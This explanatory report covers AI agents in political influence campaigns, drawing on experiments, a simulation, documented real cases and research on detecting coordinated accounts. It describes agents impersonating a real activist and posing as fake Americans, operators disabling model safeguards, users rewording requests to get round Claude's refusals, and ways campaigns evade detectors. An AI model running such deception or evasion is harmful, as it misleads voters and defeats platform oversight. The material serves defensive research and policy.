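In the other relevant experiment, described in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) mixed people and AI agents in the same groups, in varying proportions. They played a game in which random pairs described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. Over 40 rounds, groups tended to settle on a common description.

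When one player in eight was an AI, the group agreed somewhat more than an all-human group did, and the AI players seemed to adapt to the people. When one in three was an AI, agreement dropped by 23%, but people moved towards the AI players' wording more than the AI players moved towards theirs, and 61% of the words in the final descriptions came from the AI players. When three in four were AIs, agreement recovered, but around the AI players' wording. The operators made up one in five of the accounts in the USC study, which is between one in eight and one in three, the range in which the direction of influence changed.

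Chen and colleagues also found that people resisted wording from partners they believed were AI, then gradually adopted it as it came close to the group's norm. By contrast, Tomaino found that people yielded more to partners they believed were AI, though accepting a partner's argument differs from copying a partner's phrase.

In another version, the researchers told the AI players to stick more firmly to their own descriptions. Agreement in the group fell by about 10%, but the AI players' influence on the ideas in the final descriptions rose sharply relative to their influence on the words. The USC operators had a fixed message to promote, so they were probably more like these stubborn players than the flexible ones.

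Neither experiment involved politics. Nobody's identity depends on how they describe a shape, and the similarity score gave players an obvious reason to conform. The experiments also didn't test what the USC researchers fear most, which is a group of AI accounts that people believe are human and that all support the same candidate.

### Which way the simulation is likely to err

The simulation probably exaggerates how far and how fast the hashtag would spread. Its audience consisted entirely of language models, which follow others more readily than people do. The agents also received their whole feed as input at every step, whereas people skim and skip posts. This difference matters because, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness.

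The audience and the campaigners ran on the same model, which probably helped the hashtag too. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the AI players' descriptions were much more alike than people's, even before the game began. The USC campaign's wording may likewise have come naturally to its simulated audience in a way it would not have to human readers.

The error could go the other way for the 20 opponents. If models exaggerate political stereotypes, the simulated opponents may have been more stubborn than real ones. In the British experiments, nearly half of the opponents who talked to an AI changed their minds, at least for a while. The operators in the USC study also ran on a model that is now old. When Chen and colleagues gave their AI players a weaker model, the players had less influence on the group, which suggests that operators running on a current model might have more influence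 than those in the USC study.

A campaign whose agents held thousands of long private conversations could change more minds than one that spread a hashtag, provided that people were willing to talk. The hashtag figures would be a poor guide to how well those conversations worked, since most of them would not appear on the public feed.

The order of the three USC conditions is more likely to hold for people than the size of the gaps between them. A better-organized team would probably get more re-shares from a human audience too. But when adoption depends on thresholds, a little more visibility can set off a wave of adoption in one population and have no effect in a slightly more cautious one. Among people, the rise in hashtag use between the least and the most organized condition could therefore be much larger than in the simulation, or there could be no rise at all.

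## AI-run campaigns found on real platforms

Influence campaigns on real platforms now routinely use AI, but there is little public evidence that agents have run one from start to finish. Most of that evidence comes from unnamed US officials who spoke to The New York Times in September 2026. An Israeli company has also admitted that its agents controlled about a thousand accounts. In the cases that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have documented, AI mostly wrote posts and software, while people chose the aims and usually the message. Some campaigns gained tens of thousands of followers, but that does not show that they changed opinions.

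### What US officials described

Frenkel and colleagues published their New York Times investigation on 18 September 2026. According to a reprint, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), Iran, China and two Israeli companies had built agents on open-weight models from China. These agents could operate software as well as write text. Hundreds of them opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled the accounts with false posts about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages.

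The officials said this was one of the first times agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. They said that in most cases the people running the campaigns had turned off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating fake accounts. The campaigns were still crude, but some officials worried that similar ones would target American voters before the midterm elections in November.

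The officials spoke anonymously because they were not authorized to discuss the matter, and the reprint contains no prompts, logs or account names that an outsider could check. They may well be right, since intelligence agencies can obtain evidence they cannot publish. But for now, readers have to take on trust the most important claim, that the agents did nearly everything themselves.

Very little is public about the Chinese campaign. Both the reprint and The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) attribute it to the state, but neither gives its target, size or audience. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that seemed to be using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The reprint does not mention GoLaxy, so there is no public reason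 to connect the company to the campaign.

### The Iranian network in Meta's report

The Iranian campaign is easier to check because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had described what is almost certainly the same network three weeks earlier. In its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), Meta says it removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts linked to Iran. They posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta, posted anti-Republican content, and tagged real journalists and politicians. About 79,400 accounts followed them on Instagram. The officials described fake Americans in major cities who did the same things and had nearly 80,000 followers.

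The two accounts differ on the role of AI. Meta writes that people produced and amplified the content, "some of which was AI-generated", and does not mention agents in this case. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) adds only that the AI content included memes. Elsewhere in its report, Meta's detailed example of an automated campaign is an Israeli network. Meta also says it has not yet seen agentic AI "deployed extensively at scale" by the groups it tracks.

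The officials also differ from Meta on who was responsible. They called the campaign state-backed, whereas Meta reported only links to "actors in Iran."

Meta's report does not refute the officials, because Meta can see logins and posts but may not be able to tell whether a person or an agent was operating an account. Agents may also have been more active on X or TikTok, which Meta does not control. Or people may have run the accounts with AI tools, and the description may have become exaggerated as it was repeated. The published evidence establishes that an Iranian network used some AI content and attracted a large following, but the claim that agents ran it depends on the officials' account.

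The New York Times article also makes Meta's general findings sound stronger than they are. Frenkel and colleagues quote the company as saying that automated systems can now produce and distribute content with "minimal human intervention", but leave out the next words, "per unit of output". A campaign can need little human work for each piece of content even if people decide what it publishes.

### The Israeli campaigns

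IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company, is the best public example of agents controlling real accounts, because the company has confirmed that its agents do this. Former employees of NSO Group, an Israeli spyware firm blacklisted by the United States, founded IntelEye in 2023. A US security official told Frenkel and colleagues that its agents had created thousands of accounts on four platforms. The accounts replied to discussions of Israel's coming national election, with posts both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

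IntelEye's co-founder Maor Sellek gave a different version, which The Jerusalem Post (2026) summarizes. Sellek said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. Only about 1,000 worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement, with little success. Sellek called this "defensive research and testing" meant to improve the detection of such misuse, and said IntelEye does not run influence campaigns.

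If the accounts in this case were bought, the agents did not open them, which contradicts part of the officials' claim that agents handled every stage. IntelEye lost the use of nine accounts in ten, a problem the USC simulation left out by giving every operator agent a working account for the whole run.

Sellek has an interest in presenting the project as research and in playing down its effect. Posting on both sides is consistent with a technical test, but also with a demonstration for customers or a campaign to inflame an argument. Even if the purpose was research, the agents commented on real political discussions in the months before an election, and the people who read those comments had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

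Meta describes another Israeli network, which it believes worked for several paying clients. The network had 215 Facebook accounts, 1,044 Instagram accounts and four Pages. It targeted audiences in eight countries, including France, Britain and the United States, but not Israel, so it is probably not the IntelEye campaign. Meta does not name a company, and it is unclear whether this was the second Israeli campaign the officials meant.

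The people running this network called their method "Mother-Child". The main accounts, or mothers, posed as local news outlets, religious organizations and activists. Clusters of automated accounts, the children, then commented on the mothers' posts to make them look popular. The software used an AI company's service to write comments that suited each post. People set up the brands and adapted the campaigns to their clients. About 248,000 accounts followed the Instagram accounts and about 32,500 followed the Pages.

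### Nine campaigns that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that used Claude, Anthropic's language model. It is the most informative report on how people and AI divide the work of running a campaign, because an AI company can see a campaign when someone asks a model to write the posts, before a social media company usually would. Anthropic could read users' requests and Claude's responses, but it had to rely on public posts and other organizations to learn what happened next.

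Anthropic compared the campaigns' reach using the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category One covers content that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories indicate wider exposure. The scale does not measure whether anyone believed the content.

| Campaign | What Claude did | What people did | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio campaign in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | Chose the topics and talking points | Four |
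| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | Wrote and rewrote articles | Set up the sites and the political angles | Two |
| Turkish company's election platform for Malaysia | Built software to target voters and manage fake accounts | Sold the service and set targets | Two |
| Russian state media | Turned source material into articles and broadcast text | Chose, edited and published the material | None given |
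| Three Iranian state institutions | Wrote campaign plans, manuals and personas | Set the doctrine and spread the content | Three |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Wrote headlines, stories and image prompts | Set the themes and the publishing schedule | Three |
| Exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonated an activist in live chats | Supplied the doctrine and approved content | Two |
| Political posts in Kenya | Wrote and reworded posts in batches of 50 | Chose the topics, message and hashtags | One |
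| Campaign for officials of the United Arab Emirates | Wrote reports, dossiers and UN testimony | Set the mission and paid for about 300 accounts | Three |

Anthropic found most of these campaigns through its own investigations. The research group All Eyes on Wagner tipped it off about the radio campaign, and OpenAI tipped it off about the Kenyan one.

In several of the campaigns, Claude quickly did the kind of work a junior employee would do. The Russian-run campaign already had a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, and a daily schedule. The person in charge provided pro-Russian talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts. Claude also wrote the criteria for scoring the station's staff and recommended whom to keep or dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the person relabelled the criteria in neutral terms and carried on.

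The Bangladeshi campaign was more automated. One person wrote or obtained a program that repeatedly prompted Claude to write 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions. Claude produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which implies about 100 batches. Other software turned the text into videos and scheduled them for YouTube. The system followed a fixed routine, though Anthropic calls it semi-autonomous. Claude wrote the text, and nothing in the description suggests that it checked how the videos performed or changed the plan.

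The opposition group's system was closest to what the USC study calls an agent. Anthropic linked this campaign to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled movement. The group's members shared an agent with a long-term memory, which held approved sources, banned words and advice on avoiding detection. The agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. It also studied about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and held political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize they were talking to an agent. People still supervised the wider operation through a committee that approved content.

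This kind of private conversation deserves more attention than its Category Two rating suggests. In experiments, AI has shown its largest persuasive effects in conversation, and these contacts believed they were talking to someone they knew. The Breakout Scale gives higher ratings to campaigns with more public exposure, so a campaign that changed the minds of 30 well-chosen people would get a low rating. Anthropic does not report whether any of the contacts changed their minds.

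Most of the content in the nine cases drew little or no real engagement. The French agency's sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, with few visible reactions. Anthropic says it stopped this campaign and several others before they could build an audience, which partly explains their low reach. The cases it chose to report also lean towards the unusual, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its safeguards work. The campaigns with the widest reach used state broadcasters, which already had audiences.

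### OpenAI and the invented institute

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, exposed a campaign that tried harder to appear respectable. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, published on 25 August 2026, reports that OpenAI banned a group of accounts from Russia that were promoting the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as a community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI shared what it knew with Meta, which then found the campaign on its own platforms.

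Meta's investigation found that the campaign used AI extensively. It invented analysts, journalists and former officials, with AI-generated photographs and videos of the same faces speaking to the camera. It also placed fabricated research papers on real academic sites and published an index supposedly measuring each country's sovereignty. People in Russia set up the institute and paid for its advertisements.

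Meta removed seven Facebook accounts, nine Pages and eight Instagram accounts. About 200 accounts followed the Pages and about 200 followed the Instagram accounts. The campaign spent about $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram ads, or at least $16 per follower.

The operation may have done better on Telegram. Ynetnews' *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank* mentions that it promoted a German-language channel, Lahme Ente, which has about 20,000 subscribers. The campaign may have brought in very few of them, though.

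The accounts in another case used ChatGPT for more routine work. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), they asked for code to log in automatically and manage interactions across several platforms. They also had ChatGPT write and polish work reports. Managers presumably read those reports, so people still seem to have been running the campaign and using ChatGPT to automate some of their tasks.

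### How the cases compare with the simulation

The USC operator agents could post without anyone's approval, which gave them more freedom than the AI had in most of the documented cases. In Kenya, people decided on the message before they opened Claude, and in the Russian newsrooms an editor checked the model's output before it reached the public. IntelEye's agents are the most similar to those in the simulation, since the company says it gave them control of the accounts. If the officials are right that other agents also opened their own accounts, those agents did something the USC agents never had to do.

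The documented campaigns differ most from the simulation in how they were coordinated. Orlando and colleagues let the agents work out whom to re-share and which posts to promote. In the real cases, people mostly built the coordination into the system. The Mother-Child network had separate accounts for posting and for applauding. The French agency's sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another, which is consistent with one program serving all of them. Anthropic notes that shared instructions could keep a campaign consistent even when the people producing its content did not know one another.

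This is a sensible way to run a campaign, because someone who controls a thousand accounts can give them all the same instructions and has little need for them to learn to coordinate on their own. Letting agents coordinate themselves would be more useful if it made the network harder to spot or let it react faster than its owners could. The officials did say that agents coordinated their own messaging, but the reprint contains no explanation of how. The published evidence therefore confirms that AI can help coordinated campaigns, but does not yet confirm that agents on real platforms coordinate themselves as they did in the USC study.

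The Kenyan campaign's aim most closely matches that of the simulated one. It praised a politician, Energy Cabinet Secretary Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices and pushed hashtags such as #PowerReliefKE. Anthropic concluded that the posts stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform and did not reach or influence real people. In the USC simulation, by contrast, ordinary agents started using the campaign's hashtag in every condition.

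The USC platform guaranteed its campaign an audience, so one would expect the Kenyan campaign to do less well. But one failure does not show that the simulation was wrong. The Kenyan posts may have been worse than the simulated ones, and Anthropic does not report how many people saw them.

### Followers and opinions

DiResta's article takes its opening examples from Anthropic's report, including the Iranian propagandists who used Claude to draft their doctrine and plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. These examples show that a small office can produce more writing, in more languages, and with fewer signs that a foreign government is behind it. DiResta argues that influence on public opinion is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

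A post changes an opinion only if a real person sees it, pays attention, finds it believable, and then holds a different view for long enough to matter. AI makes posts cheaper to write and may make them more convincing, but a campaign can still fail at any of the other steps. The International Burke Institute, for example, had some of the most elaborate AI personas in Meta's report but one of the smallest followings.

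Follower counts measure only a small part of this process. Meta counts accounts, some of which may be fake or inactive. The Iranian network's 79,400 followers were spread over 31 Instagram accounts, some of which were meme pages. People who followed a page for its jokes may have scrolled past the politics, and those who liked the anti-Republican jokes may already have disliked Republicans.

Another network in Meta's report, which had links to Russia, exploited this deliberately. It bought advertisements with patriotic but non-political themes, built up an audience, and then mixed political posts into its feeds. About 184,200 accounts followed its Pages. Because they had signed up for non-political content, the number measures the campaign's possible reach but not how many people agreed with it.

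Reactions are better evidence than followers, but they can also be poor evidence. The Record reported on an earlier Iranian network whose Instagram personas had about 41,000 followers but got minimal engagement from real users. The platform for Malaysia had a setting for the number of artificial views each target should receive, so a client who judged the campaign by its views would be relying on a number the seller had set. Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the prime minister's account.

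None of this proves that the campaigns had no effect. The companies did not survey the audiences, and a campaign could change what people talk about, or make them less willing to trust what they read, without getting many likes. A campaign that moved a few thousand votes could also matter in a close election. To measure these effects, researchers would need to know what people thought before they saw the posts and compare those people with similar people who did not see the posts. Comparing followers with everyone else would not be enough, because followers chose to follow the account.

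### Why open-weight models matter

Anthropic and OpenAI could stop the campaigns in their reports from using their models because they run those models on machines they control. Every request passes through their systems, so they can look for suspicious patterns and ban customers. They can also train the models to refuse such requests.

A campaign that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware faces none of these controls. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Frenkel and colleagues that no company can shut such a system down. The people running it can also alter the model so that it stops refusing, and the developer cannot recall copies it has already released. A campaign that rents an open-weight model through someone else's online service loses this protection, since the service can close its account.

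The safeguards on closed models make a difference, although a determined user can get around some of them. Claude refused to name real people as militants in the Central African Republic, where security forces could have acted against those named, so the user switched to claims from anonymous sources. In the Malaysian case, Claude objected to a fabricated dossier, and the user negotiated milder wording. With an altered open-weight model, neither user would have needed to compromise.

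Bans are imperfect too. The person behind the Bangladeshi campaign rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and the Iranian institutions used foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location. A provider can still interrupt a campaign and make it harder to run. Open-weight models remove that obstacle, but they do not supply an audience or working social media accounts. IntelEye had a model that nobody could easily take away, yet it found most of its accounts useless.

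Open-weight models also make campaigns harder to document. Anthropic could work out who chose the message in Kenya because it had the user's requests. When a model runs on a private machine, only the machine's owner has those records. Investigators can examine the posts and accounts, but they may have to infer whether an agent or a person planned the campaign. The public may therefore have the least evidence of autonomy in the campaigns most likely to run without human help.

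## Whether platforms can detect coordinated AI accounts

USC researcher Luceri told Ballon that automated campaigns could be much harder to detect, but the team also argued that how such accounts behave together reveals them. Both claims are partly right. Recent tests suggest that AI-written posts evade many older detectors, and that comparing accounts with one another can still expose a campaign that promotes one message heavily. Quieter campaigns often go undetected, and the same methods also flag genuine communities. Orlando and colleagues did not run a detector on their own agents, so this evidence comes from other studies.

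### How detectors link accounts

A common method is to look for accounts that re-share the same posts. Menczer's group described it in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020), and Luceri and Ferrara used a version in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023). The software first builds a table of who re-shared what, with a row for each account and a column for each post.

It then gives rare posts more weight, because two accounts that re-share the same obscure post are more likely to be coordinated than two that re-share a post half the platform has re-shared. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) uses the weight ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that re-shared the post. The invented example below shows three accounts, A, B and C, on a platform of 1,000 accounts, with the posts in rows.

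| Post | Accounts that re-shared it | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral post | 500 | 1.10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obscure post 1 | 10 | 4.62 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Obscure post 2 | 10 | 4.62 | Yes | No | No |
| Obscure post 3 | 10 | 4.62 | No | No | Yes |

Each "yes" counts as the post's weight and each "no" as zero, which gives every account a list of numbers. The software compares two lists by their cosine similarity:

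Σ*ab* / (√Σ*a*² × √Σ*b*²)

For A and B, the numerator is 1.10² + 4.62², or about 22.5, and the denominator is 6.62 × 4.74, or about 31.4, which gives a similarity of 0.72. A and C share only the viral post and score 0.04, while B and C score 0.05. Without the weights, B and C would have scored 0.50.

Finally, the software discards the weak links and looks for clusters among the rest. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the link between A and B would remain. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* instead kept the most suspicious 0.5% of links. The same steps work for shared web links and hashtags. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) shows a cluster of accounts that used identical sequences of hashtags.

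The USC study's co-retweet similarity is this same measure, and its operators scored about two and a half to three times as high as ordinary agents. This gives some support to the claim that group behaviour can reveal AI accounts. But the researchers already knew which ten accounts to compare, which a detector would have to work out. The operators also had no instruction to avoid looking alike, and agents told to vary what they posted and re-shared might not stand out on this measure.

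### Similar accounts may be independent

A fixed similarity cut-off has a serious flaw, because very active accounts overlap by chance. Silva, Luceri, Menczer and colleagues give an example from a Cuban operation on Twitter. Two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74, but the score was surprising only for the pair that was much less active.

To check this, the researchers simulated accounts that were just as active but picked hashtags at random, with popular hashtags more likely to come up. They did this 100,000 times and counted how often the random similarity was at least as high as the observed similarity. This happened less than 1% of the time for the less active pair and more than 90% of the time for the busier pair, so the busier pair's overlap was lower than chance would usually produce.

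The USC comparison does not correct for how active each account was. If the operators re-shared more often than the ordinary agents, that could account for some of the gap in their scores.

Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine real operations, combining evidence from re-shares, hashtags and web links. They measured its success by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random campaign account as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. The best version averaged about 0.75, but its scores ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where it tended to rank genuine accounts as more suspicious than the campaign's. These figures exclude accounts with too little activity to compare, including about half of the roughly 10,000 campaign accounts.

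A tight cluster of accounts isn't necessarily a campaign either. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, analysed 26 operations and found unusually dense groups of accounts almost everywhere they looked, including where the group was not the operation. The best earlier method had a median F1 score of 0.39. F1 combines the share of the campaign's accounts that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct, so a detector that found 39% of the accounts and was right about 39% of its flags would score 0.39. Iannucci and colleagues reached 0.62 with their best combination of signal and statistical model, but they had to tell the software how many campaign accounts to look for.

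They also calculated when detection becomes impossible. Their measure of signal strength is how far the average pair of teammates scores above the average independent pair, in standard deviations. For a small team of *k* accounts among *n*, no test can reliably tell that the team exists if the signal is below about

√(2 ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1))

Among 10,000 accounts, the limit below which no test could detect coordination is 1.24 for a team of ten and 0.31 for a team of 100. The smaller team can therefore coordinate about four times as strongly before any test could find it. Combining several kinds of behaviour lowers the limit. In theory, four equally informative kinds halve it, but the gain was smaller in the real operations, partly because different accounts took part in each kind of behaviour.

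### What exposed fox8

All of those operations predate ChatGPT. The best-known early botnet to use ChatGPT is fox8, which Yang and Menczer found on Twitter and described in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023). Its 1,140 accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency and suspicious websites. They used stolen selfies to pose as people and replied to one another.

Yang and Menczer found the accounts because their software sometimes posted ChatGPT's refusals by mistake, including the phrase "as an AI language model". A search for that phrase returned tweets from 9,112 accounts, but most of a sample of 100 seemed to belong to people quoting ChatGPT. Some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news. The researchers then collected every account that linked to any of the three.

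Botometer, a widely used tool that scores one account at a time, recognized almost none of the bots. Using a text detector made by OpenAI, the researchers found a cut-off that gave an F1 score of 0.84 on a test set with equal numbers of bots and people. But the same cut-off flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts, or 41%. The researchers checked the 250 highest scorers by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. The detector had misclassified very short tweets such as "thank you" and "amen".

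The botnet's group behaviour was much more revealing. A pair of fox8 accounts was about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as a pair from a comparison group of people interested in AI. Yang and Menczer concluded that coordination could expose the botnet, but they measured these patterns after finding it and warned that they might not reveal others. They also suspected that fox8 was unusual mainly because its operator was careless. Their search would have missed a botnet whose operator filtered out the refusals.

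### Tests on newer AI accounts

Judging accounts or posts one at a time still works poorly. According to *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), people identify AI-written text with only 50% to 52% accuracy. Language models can also be poor at spotting bots. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta et al., 2026), a small Llama model given no examples correctly classified 51% of the accounts in a standard Twitter dataset. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) reports that detectors' accuracy fell from 80.5% on one simulated network of AI accounts to 61.9% on a more realistic one.

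*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) provides the most informative test of group detection. The researchers collected real messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran in 2025, then added fake campaigns of five to 20 channels. A language model wrote the fake channels' posts. Most were ordinary news, but a few pushed an invented story. Because the researchers had created the campaigns, they knew which channels a detector should find.

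| What the detector compared | Where it worked | Where it struggled |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts (perfect) | Reworded posts (AUC 0.36–0.53) |
| Shared web links | Posts with the same link (perfect) | Posts without links (no use) |
| Timing | Posts close together (0.95–0.97) | Posts spread out over time (0.42–0.54) |
| Similar wording | Stories with distinctive names (0.86–0.93) | Small campaigns (0.63) |
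| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts per channel a day (1.00) | One vague campaign post per channel a day (0.87–0.94) |

The last row supports both of the USC claims. Rewording posts defeated the simplest detectors with no downside for the campaign, but comparing the posts' meanings caught every busy campaign, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. This method would probably have caught the USC operators easily, since they posted very similar messages and promoted them heavily.

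Detection of the quiet campaigns reached an AUC of 0.87 to 0.94 but was of little practical use. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one that belonged to the campaign, because some genuine news channels resembled one another more closely than the campaign's channels did. The researchers also set the schedule and the stories, and the model supplied the wording, so the test did not cover agents that plan their own campaigns.

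Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, tested simulated accounts that learn. The accounts began by imitating campaigns that Twitter had exposed between 2018 and 2021, then trained in turns with a detector, so that each side adapted to the other. A detector trained only on the old campaigns missed 43% of the adaptive accounts. The best detector, which had trained against many kinds of adaptive account, missed 15% and wrongly flagged 10% of genuine users.

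When the simulated accounts learned only to attract engagement, they generally became easier to detect. They took up fast, emotional re-sharing, as many of the old campaigns had. A campaign may therefore have to give up some reach to stay hidden, though accounts that trained both to attract engagement and to avoid detection kept part of each gain. A model predicted the engagement, so the result depends on how well that model reflects real users.

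These studies relied mostly on behaviour that outsiders could see. Platforms may detect coordinated accounts better because they also have logins and other private records. They do find some campaigns, such as the networks Meta removed in 2026, but nobody knows how many they miss.

### False alarms and genuine groups

When operators are rare, even an accurate detector is wrong about many of the accounts it flags. Suppose that 1% of a platform's 100,000 accounts are operators. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts would flag 950 operators and 990 innocent users, so only 49% of the flagged accounts would be operators. If one account in 1,000 were an operator, that share would drop to about 9%.

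Tian and Rizoiu's best detector would do much worse in the first case. With their error rates, it would catch 850 operators and flag 9,900 innocent users, so only about 8% of the accounts it flagged would be operators. A platform could use it to choose accounts for a closer look, but should not ban people based on its results.

A second check with the same accuracy would raise the 49% to about 99% if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. In practice, the mistakes overlap because some genuine accounts behave alike. Fans promote the same song, and protesters agree on a slogan and a time to post. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) separates coordination from inauthenticity and harm, since activists can coordinate openly under their own names and a single fake account can act alone. Its review of earlier work found much more success in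 detecting coordination than in telling whether it was authentic.

Researchers have also inferred coordination that the evidence did not support. Iannucci and colleagues recount that earlier studies suggested different states were coordinating their operations on Twitter. When Pantè and colleagues, including Luceri and Ferrara, added ordinary accounts for comparison, the statistical evidence disappeared.

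The errors can also fall more heavily on particular political groups. To catch 80% of the channels in one of the quiet Telegram campaigns, Antonakaki and Ioannidis had to flag 16.6% of genuine channels too. That rate was 27% for channels aligned with Iran, 16% for pro-Russian ones and 2% for Palestinian and Arab ones, and no Israeli channel was flagged. But during the war between Iran and Israel, another detector, which compared wording, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. Eight channels are too few to give a precise rate, but a platform that used either detector without checking its results could punish one side of a conflict.

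People influenced by a campaign may also look like part of it. In a simulated version of the Telegram network, about 65 ordinary channels were flagged in each run of one campaign, and 11 of them had repeated the campaign's story after it appeared in their feeds. An ordinary user who adopted the USC campaign's hashtag could be flagged for the same reason.

Deciding how many false alarms to accept is partly a value judgement. Tian and Rizoiu trained their detector to treat a missed operator as twice as bad as a wrongly flagged user. A platform could reasonably do the reverse, especially if many campaigns achieve little. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, where 1% of users saw 70% of the content and there was no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

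### Proposed remedies

Schroeder and colleagues, writing in *Science* in January 2026, want to make manipulation more expensive and more likely to be exposed, though they do not expect detection to stop every campaign. Their main technical proposal is for platforms to monitor live traffic for unlikely patterns of coordination, with public audits of the results. Platforms would be checking how accounts behave, so nobody would have to rule on whether political claims are true.

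They suggest testing the detectors on simulated swarms, and write that simulation "may be the only reliable window" into how such swarms behave. But in the Telegram study, every detector that Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried failed inside their simulation, including the one that had caught all the busy campaigns in real data. By that detector's measure, posts from the simulated genuine channels were about 40 times more alike than posts from real ones, so a campaign no longer stood out. A platform that tuned its detector on such a simulation could reject a method that works on real data.

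Users could also get an optional "AI shield", which would label or hide posts that probably come from a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that a swarm could abuse the feedback system by reporting its opponents and approving its own posts. They worry more about another of their proposals, in which clearly labelled AI agents would answer a campaign with accurate information. A government could use such agents to drown out dissent, so Schroeder and colleagues would allow them only under independent oversight.

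Stronger proof of identity would make fake accounts more expensive. But millions of people have no official identification, criminals can hijack verified accounts, and dissidents may need to stay anonymous. Schroeder and colleagues therefore favour systems that let someone prove they are a person without revealing who they are. Menczer, writing in Stuff, also wants companies to put watermarks in AI-generated content. Watermarks would help with commercial models, but Yang and Menczer noted in 2023 that people who run open models may be able to remove the marks.

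### Incentives, data and disclosure

Platforms have a reason to leave fake accounts alone. Removing bots can shrink a platform's user count, as Luceri points out, and it can also reduce advertising income, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Too many bots could drive real users away, though, so Schroeder and colleagues expect companies to limit bots without trying to eliminate them. They propose auditing figures for bot traffic and withholding payment for content that swarms spread. Platforms that refused to comply could lose access to app stores or advertising markets. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that governments could enforce such rules selectively against platforms they dislike.

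Outside researchers could check what platforms miss, but they have lost access to much of the data they need. Menczer found fox8 shortly before Twitter, now X, ended free academic access to its data. Many studies still rely on campaigns that Twitter itself identified, and the 20 campaigns in Tian and Rizoiu's work end in February 2021. These archives contain only the campaigns Twitter caught, which probably makes detectors look better than they are. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to data for studying certain risks to society.

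Schroeder and colleagues also want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated fake activity, and to provide a way to correct mistakes. California's SB 1001, in force since 2019, prohibits bot operators from deceiving people in the state about a bot's artificial identity in order to influence their vote, unless the bot discloses what it is. The law places no duty on platforms, and a foreign government running a covert campaign has little reason to obey it.
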